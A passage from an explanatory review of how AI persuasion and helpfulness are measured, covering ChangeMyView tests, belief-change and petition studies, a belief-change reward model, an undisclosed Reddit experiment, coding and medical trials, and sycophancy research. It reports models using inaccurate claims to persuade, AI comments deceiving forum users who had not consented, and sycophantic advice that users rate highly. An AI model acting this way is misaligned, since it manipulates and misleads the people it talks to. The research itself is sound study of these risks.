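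Much of the gap between 72% and the 54% to 59% range comes from comparing the model with a majority in the first case and an individual in the second, so the results conflict less than they seem to about whether models can judge persuasion. If two participants agree 56% of the time and every pair of arguments has the same split, about 67% of people prefer the more popular argument. A model that matches the majority 72% of the time would then match a randomly chosen participant only about 58% of the time (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33), which is close to GPT-5.5's accuracy on deltas. The 72% is also uncertain because it rests on 50 pairs about one topic, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 83%.

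The two studies also recorded different things. Deltas mark changes of view, but participants in the plastics study only chose between arguments. The study didn't measure whether either argument changed their opinion of the ban, which they could all have supported from the start. GPT-5-mini's agreement with the participants supports using it as a cheap substitute for a panel of raters, but any flaws in the panel's judgments would also apply to the model's.

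Those errors can add up. Suppose a panel's majority picks the more persuasive of two messages 58% of the time, as in O'Keefe's review, and a model agrees with the majority 72% of the time. If the model's disagreements are unrelated to which message persuades, the model will pick the more persuasive one in about 54% of pairs (0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42). Bamberger and colleagues say their method would work with any source of preferences and propose measuring belief change in future studies.

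## What do AI persuasion evaluations record?

Some tests of how persuasive AI models are score a model by how raters grade its arguments, without checking whether any reader changed their mind. Other tests record what people believed before and after talking to a model, or what they then chose, signed or paid. These measures are better evidence of persuasion, but they also have weaknesses. The models that change the most opinions aren't always the ones that get the most people to act.

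### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on its o1 model, describes a test meant to "directly measure persuasiveness". OpenAI collected posts from ChangeMyView along with persuasive human replies, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 grades.

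The test's results are ratings of the models' replies by third-party evaluators, not by the original posters, who could have awarded deltas. The test didn't record whether the evaluators' own opinions changed.

OpenAI turned the grades into a percentile, which it defined as the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored about 80% to 90%. OpenAI's o3-mini system card (2025) gives the same range for o3-mini.

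A model could reach the 82nd percentile without persuading anyone. Suppose evaluators give 82 of 100 human replies to the post about speed limits a 2 and the other 18 a 3, and give every model reply a 3. If ties don't count as wins, a random model reply beats a random human reply 82% of the time. But evaluators who already supported speed limits had no opposing view to give up, and those who opposed them may have taken a 3 to mean a decent argument that didn't convince them.

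The percentile also doesn't measure how large the difference in scores is. If the 18 best human replies and all the model replies had scored 5 instead of 3, the model would still be at the 82nd percentile.

OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" above the 95th percentile, which may be impossible to reach on a five-point scale. If evaluators gave 10% of the human replies a 5, a model that always scored 5 would win 90% of comparisons and tie the rest. Counting each tie as half a win would bring it to 95%, which is still not above the threshold.

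The result also depends on how consistent the evaluators are. If human and model grades both follow bell curves with the same spread, the percentile is:

percentile = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A model at the 88th percentile has a d of about 1.66. Suppose half the variance in grades comes from some evaluators being harsher or more careless than others. Averaging many grades for each reply would remove that noise and raise d to 2.35, which puts the model at the 95th percentile. OpenAI could push a model past its own threshold by hiring more evaluators to grade each reply.

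OpenAI's other persuasion tests had similar limits. In one, people chose which of two political messages they found more persuasive, and o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. Another, MakeMePay, recorded whether the target paid, but the target was a model. A model playing a con artist tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been told it had $100. The version of o1 with safety training received a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations, 3 points more than the version without it, but collected 4% of the available money, 1 point less. Which version was more manipulative depends on whether one counts payments or dollars, and neither figure shows how a person would have responded.

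### The end of OpenAI's persuasion category

These tests helped OpenAI decide how dangerous a model was. It rated o1 and o3-mini as Medium risk for persuasion, the highest level at which its rules allowed release. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the original rules reserved the Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Evaluators' grades are weak evidence of that ability, because they don't record whether anyone acts.

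OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. The framework covers severe harms, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

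Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. None of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned the quality of its ChangeMyView test.

### Persuasive style and persuasive attempts

A text can use persuasive language without persuading anyone. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) defined persuasive language as a style of writing that uses rhetorical devices to influence the reader. They had language models rewrite short texts from news stories, election debates, ChangeMyView and other sources to sound more or less persuasive. For each of the 2,697 pairs of original and rewritten texts, three annotators chose the one with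 more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Pauli and colleagues say they don't measure whether persuasion succeeds, so their claim matches their data. A measure of style is still useful. For example, they found that giving Llama 3 different personas changed how persuasive its paraphrases sounded, even when they instructed it only to paraphrase.

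But a style score is a doubtful proxy for persuasion. Adding "Wake up!" and three rhetorical questions to the traffic reply would probably raise its style score, yet in Tan and colleagues' data, the replies that won deltas used calmer language than those that didn't. Style was also hard to judge on ChangeMyView texts. When models tried to make those texts more persuasive, the annotators' choices showed no agreement with the models' instructions.

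Other evaluations measure whether a model tries to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) uses a judge model to rate each message from 0 to 100 for how far it attempts to persuade the user, "regardless of whether persuasion has actually occurred". This score is useful for testing whether a model will agree to argue for something harmful, though even a clumsy attempt can score 100.

Researchers have also tested whether scores like these predict changes in belief. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For instance, someone who asked whether mental health apps help rated the claim that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices. In some conversations,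 GPT-4o had a hidden goal that was either harmful, such as promoting a product, or meant to benefit the user.

The team then scored the conversations with prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs moved. But the analysis used the absolute size of each change, so someone who moved 10 points away from the hidden goal counted the same as someone who moved 10 points towards it. Careless use of the slider would also have registered as belief change. Manipulation scores might better predict movement in the intended direction. Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict the belief changes directly. Their predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, although some models consistently overestimated the changes and others underestimated them.

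### Recording beliefs

Singh and colleagues checked their models using Anthropic's before-and-after ratings, which come from an early test of AI-written arguments by Durmus and colleagues in 2024. According to Shen and colleagues, the study found that the leading models of the time were approaching human persuasiveness on emerging policy topics.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested conversations on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers calculated the persuasive effect by comparing these participants with a control group:

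effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

The control group matters because people's answers can change between two surveys even if nobody tries to persuade them. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.6.

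Conversations with GPT-4o were also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. A test that uses single replies, as OpenAI's did, therefore misses much of a model's persuasive ability, whether the test records ratings or beliefs.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares models with campaign advertisements. Its two experiments in late 2025 had 19,145 participants and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the first experiment, talking to a model raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

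The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement, but it doesn't show that models argue better than people. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. These results also reduce support to yes or no, so a participant who went from neutral to mildly in favour counted as persuaded, but one who went from strongly to mildly opposed did not.

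Chen, Kalla and Le also tested the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked well for Hackenburg and colleagues. Although both studies measured opinion change, the instruction made no clear difference overall in Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared models with people in the same kind of text conversation. AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

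The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a conversation, and a panel grading single replies would probably not discover this.

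### Recording choices

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a ten-question quiz that paid participants for correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer could therefore lose them money, whereas participants who only report a new opinion lose nothing. Each question had two options. Some quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. The experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took the quiz.

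| Answer the persuader argued for | Chose it with Claude | Chose it with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These percentages include people who would have chosen the answer anyway, so they aren't persuasive effects. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people taking the quiz alone are right 75% of the time. Claude would then have raised the share of correct answers by 13.6 points when it was truthful (88.6 − 75), and the share of wrong answers by 20.7 points when it was deceptive (45.7 − 25). Its deceptive arguments would have changed more answers, even though people followed them only about half as often. Liu and colleagues had 180 people take the quiz without a persuader to allow this kind of comparison. They also found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions while the human persuaders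 did not, so a test with a single conversation might overstate a model's influence on regular users.

Opinion change may be a poor guide to political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

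The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

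In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

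Participants in both experiments also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Conditions with higher ratings changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, so the ratings could have been a good guide to which version changed opinions. They would not have helped predict signatures, because their correlations with signing were slightly negative.

Models can nonetheless have large effects on behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with expert humans and found that it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

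### A reward model trained on belief change

For the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on changes in people's beliefs instead of preference pairs. They took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to predict the change in belief from the conversation so far.

They then used the reward model's predictions to choose other models' replies. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply. This process did not change the persuading model.

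The benefit depends on how accurate the reward model is and how much the candidate replies differ. If the effects of the replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects, the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring reply is:

gain = r × s × m

Here m rises with the number of candidates, from about 1.63 for 12 to 1.87 for 20, which increases the gain by only about 15%.

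The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, using about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Method | Models | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama 3.1, small and large | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1, small and large | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
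| Reward model, second experiment | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08 points (not significant) | – |
| Reward model, third experiment | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 | +0.80 points | – |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained less, which the researchers suggest may be because their candidate replies were more alike.

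The Llama models' accuracy fell when the reward model chose their replies. The gain of 2.32 is a shift on a 100-point agreement scale, and the loss of 2.22 is a change in the percentage of factual claims that a web-searching model judged accurate, so their sizes can't be compared directly. That model's judgements correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

More persuasive conversations generally contained more factual claims, and the reward model added about one claim per conversation. The researchers found some evidence that the inaccuracy was a side effect of making more claims. When they told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. The reward model may not have favoured false claims as such, but it wasn't trained to avoid them either, since its training data recorded only whether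 beliefs changed. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

Training on a direct outcome avoids mistaking popularity for persuasion, but it doesn't make that outcome a good goal. A developer who wanted arguments to be both persuasive and accurate would also need to measure accuracy.

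### Weaknesses of before-and-after tests

People in a persuasion study can usually tell what the researchers are testing, and some may report a change of opinion because they think the researchers want one. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Comparing them with a control group that discusses a neutral topic doesn't remove the effect, because a neutral conversation gives no hint about which answer the researchers want. If a conversation changes people's opinions by 6 points and the demand effect adds 3, the measured change will be 9 points.

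Rankings of models should be more reliable than estimates of how far each one moves people. If two models argue for the same position and have real effects of 6 and 4 points, politeness might add 3 points to both measured effects, but the gap would remain 2. Demand effects could still distort a ranking if one model made its purpose more obvious.

Researchers can also make a study's purpose harder for participants to guess, or make going along with it financially costly. Shen and colleagues included distractor questions and asked participants to describe what had influenced them. In the quiz, participants who accepted a wrong answer to please their partner lost money.

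Differences between models are often small, which makes them expensive to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after adjusting for their initial ones, and d is the difference between the groups. If s is 20 points, detecting a 9-point effect takes about 80 people per group, but detecting a 1-point difference between two models takes about 6,300 per group. This helps explain why the *Levers* experiments needed tens of thousands of participants, and why a developer releasing models every few months might prefer ratings.

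Effects can also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained, so a 10-point change would have shrunk to about 4 points. The remaining effect is also some evidence against demand effects, since people had less reason to please the researchers a month later, although some may have tried to match their earlier answers.

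Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so their ranking of models could be different a month later. If one model moved people by 10 points and 36% of that effect remained after a month, while another moved them by 9 points and 42% remained, the second would then be slightly ahead, at 3.8 points to 3.6.

Most of these participants were also paid to take part. In the *Levers* experiments, they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many found them interesting. But they had signed up for a study and knew they would be talking to an AI. The UK AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it remains unclear whether people would have such long political conversations voluntarily.

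### An undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The team, which had approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee, avoided an artificial setting by posting AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without telling its users. For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the team posted the winner from an account it controlled. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

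The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's past posts and comments. In the community condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

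| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. They usually appeared soon after the post, which helps on this forum, but the team found similar results after controlling for timing. The human rate averages everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who may have put in little effort, but the personalised comments also did better than 98% of the most successful users.

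The results are less certain because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those that were later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI rate would be 6.6% across all 1,061 posts, still more than twice the human rate.

The model trained on winning comments did worst of the three, though it still beat the human average. That fits the *Levers* result, in which imitating persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. A model that learns to copy successful comments may also copy features that had nothing to do with their success. However, the difference could also come from the underlying models, because the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of three models.

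The accounts also collected more than 10,000 karma. The team reported only the total, so readers can't tell whether the comments that won deltas also got more votes.

The experiment's realism depended on deceiving forum users, who hadn't agreed to take part, into believing they were arguing with other people. The team had also used their past comments to infer personal characteristics. When the team disclosed the experiment in 2025, the forum's moderators and many of its users objected to the lack of consent, and the team decided not to publish the full study. A future team could ask posters in advance whether they would accept replies from unidentified AI accounts, though people who agreed might be more open to persuasion than those who refused.

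## Do helpfulness votes and ratings track actual help?

A helpful answer leaves someone better off, for example because their code now works or they see a doctor in time. Users notice some failures, such as a refusal or an irrelevant answer, but they are much worse at noticing factual errors, wasted time and bad advice. To notice those, they would have to check the answer, wait for the consequences, or know how they would have managed without it.

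### Forum votes as helpfulness labels

Most people who vote on a forum answer didn't ask the question. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) nevertheless turns Reddit votes into about 385,000 preference pairs, meant to reflect which of two answers is more helpful. The pairs come from 18 communities on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and developers can use them to train reward models.

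Each pair in SHP consists of two comments replying directly to a post that asks a question or gives an instruction. The comment with the higher score is the preferred one, but SHP includes the pair only if that comment was posted later than the other. This rule is meant to stop comments from winning just because they were posted early. The post needs a score of at least 10, and each comment needs more upvotes than downvotes.

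SHP would exclude the two replies about speed limits if, as in the earlier example, the courts reply arrived first and finished with more karma. It does include 41,646 other pairs from ChangeMyView, about 11% of its total. Wei and colleagues used karma from that forum to label persuasiveness, Dutta and colleagues used it to label argument quality, and SHP uses it to label helpfulness. The same votes are unlikely to be a good measure of all three.

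The timing rule also makes anything typical of late comments more common in preferred comments, because the preferred comment is always the later one. Suppose 10% of later comments and 2% of earlier ones contain the phrase "as others have said", and readers don't care about it either way. In pairs where only one comment has the phrase, that comment will be the preferred one 84% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to give higher scores to comments with the phrase.

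SHP gives each pair of comments a score ratio, the preferred comment's score divided by the other's. Its creators suggest training only on pairs above a certain ratio, such as 2, because a larger lead is a stronger signal. But the ratio doesn't reflect how many people voted. Reddit comments start with a score of 1, so scores of 4 and 2 can come from four upvotes, yet they have the same ratio as scores of 400 and 200. If readers liked two comments equally and saw them equally often, the later one would get at least three of the four upvotes 31% of the time.

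SHP's creators trained a model that picked the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs, but predicting votes well doesn't make votes a measure of help. They warn that the preferred answer isn't necessarily the more factual one, that most comments cite no sources, and that visible scores influence later voters.

One question in the SHP dataset comes from a cook who had to separate about ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds. A commenter suggested an enzyme that breaks down the connective tissue in citrus fruit, and wondered whether it would work on raspberries too. Readers could upvote this idea without knowing whether it would work, and SHP doesn't record whether the cook tried it.

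A larger successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs from 129 communities, 70 on Reddit and 59 on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. It includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, on the grounds that voters probably marked them down for being wrong. That is plausible for programming questions, because readers can run the code. Stack Exchange also lets the person who asked mark one answer as accepted, which is closer to a record of whether it helped, but SHP-2's data fields contain only the votes. Anthropic had already used Stack Exchange votes in 2021 to train preference models before training them further on smaller sets of human judgements.

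### Time saved

Researchers can compare approval with help more directly in programming, because they can test whether the code works and time how long it took to write. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while others had either a chatbot or an autocomplete tool. A task counted as solved once the code passed hidden tests.

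The researchers recorded how often participants accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
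| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | – | – | 6.9 |

The changes are relative to an average of 400 seconds without AI. Only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. GPT-4o's rating isn't comparable with the others because participants rated chatbots higher than autocomplete, even though they worked at roughly the same speed with both.

Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. That conclusion relies mainly on CodeLlama-34b, which had the lowest approval on every measure but seemed to save about a minute per task. With the chat versions, participants finished tasks 22.8% faster using CodeLlama-34b than using the smaller CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). But the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants accepted their suggestions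 or copied their code. It is therefore safer to conclude that users failed to notice which model was better than that they preferred the worse one. Approval also matched speed for GPT-3.5, which ranked first on both among the three models that participants used in both forms.

Participants complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. These annoyances were easier to notice than the time the model saved.

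Whether programmers kept a suggestion was more informative than whether they accepted it, because they often accept a suggestion to read it properly and then delete it. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain in the code over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed.

Users can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

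The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers logged the longer times themselves and still thought they had been faster. They did each task only once, so they had no direct comparison. The trial didn't collect thumbs-up votes, but a developer who thinks a tool has saved them 12 minutes will probably rate it as helpful.

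The slowdown is out of date, because AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

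METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Measuring them became harder as developers grew to like the tools. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, saving 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 7%.

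Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, this kind of comparison can't show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

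Surveys are cheaper but depend on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to the project. Even an accurate estimate of time saved can therefore overstate how much AI helped.

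METR also doubts the size of these estimates. It reviewed seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### Errors that users don't notice

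Someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had already agreed on the correct answers. Some participants consulted one of three models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

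When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, and the two groups chose the right level of care about equally often.

Some participants left out important symptoms, but the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants often failed to include it in their answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those participants listed in their final answers. Participants therefore did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. If people can't tell which suggestions are correct, they won't reliably give those suggestions a thumbs-up.

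In one case, two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each participant saw only their own answer, so the second had no conflicting advice to make them suspicious.

Testing the models' medical knowledge would not have shown how little they helped people. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions where people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o did better than the real participants, and their results were a poor predictor of the participants' results. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms and explaining their advice, but researchers would need to test that with real users.

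One participant explained their decision with "the AI seemed pretty confident". Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They told several models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no special instruction. Crowdworkers marked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

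| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers (2.2%), where the researchers found the most (24.6%). The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences between the kinds in their results could be due to chance. They also acknowledged that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative answers is too large to put down to chance, and it suggests that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors there.

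The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

Combining several people's judgements may have hidden more errors. Hosking and colleagues generally collected four judgements of each answer and used the most common one, averaging them if there was a tie. This removes careless marks, but it can also overrule the one person who looked up the fact. Suppose each crowdworker has a 30% chance of spotting a particular error. At least three of the four will spot it only 8% of the time. Counting each tie as half a detection raises the rate to 22%, which is still lower than one person's 30%.

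Crowdworkers tended to give more assertive answers higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that they were rewarding the tone, because better answers may sound more assertive.

### Advice that users prefer

People seeking personal advice may prefer an answer that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read AI advice that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

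| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the advice's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain these results.

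In conversations about people's own conflicts, sycophancy raised the average quality rating by a modest 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The study's margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if the ratings follow bell curves, a random sycophantic conversation would get a higher rating than a random non-sycophantic one about 59% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, even a preference this small can lead a reward model to favour sycophancy.

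It is harder to establish whether the advice left people worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise or make amends, not whether anyone did so. Less willingness isn't always bad, since some people may have done nothing wrong. The first experiment itself relied on a Reddit vote to determine who was in the wrong. In the second, participants described their own conflicts, and no outsider heard the other side.

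Participants rated the sycophantic AI higher even though it was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. Most people would expect good advice to include that perspective.

### When approval is enough

Users are much better at judging faults they can see in the answer itself. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 answers for overall quality and another to mark their errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about facts (0.64). When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, crowdworkers rated it lower than the real answer over 97% of the time. A thumbs-down can therefore be good evidence that a chatbot refused to help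 or misunderstood the question.

Approval is also a fair measure when satisfaction is the aim. If someone asks for a joke and finds it funny, the joke has worked. A stranger's rating would be less useful because their sense of humour may differ.

When users can check an answer, the timing of their rating matters. The cook with the raspberries could judge the enzyme suggestion much better on Monday than on Friday, and a programmer can judge code better after running it. But checking has limits, since the developers in METR's first trial could test their code and still not know how long the work would have taken without AI.

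Approval is weakest as evidence of help for medical, legal and personal advice whose quality becomes clear only later, if at all. Often a single rating covers both things the user can judge and things they can't. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an appeal against a parking fine. They can see immediately whether the letter is clear and polite, but if it cites the wrong rule, they may not find out until the appeal fails. A thumbs-up given right after reading is very weak evidence that the letter will get the fine cancelled, though it is good evidence that they liked it.

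## Do votes on model answers and stories measure quality?

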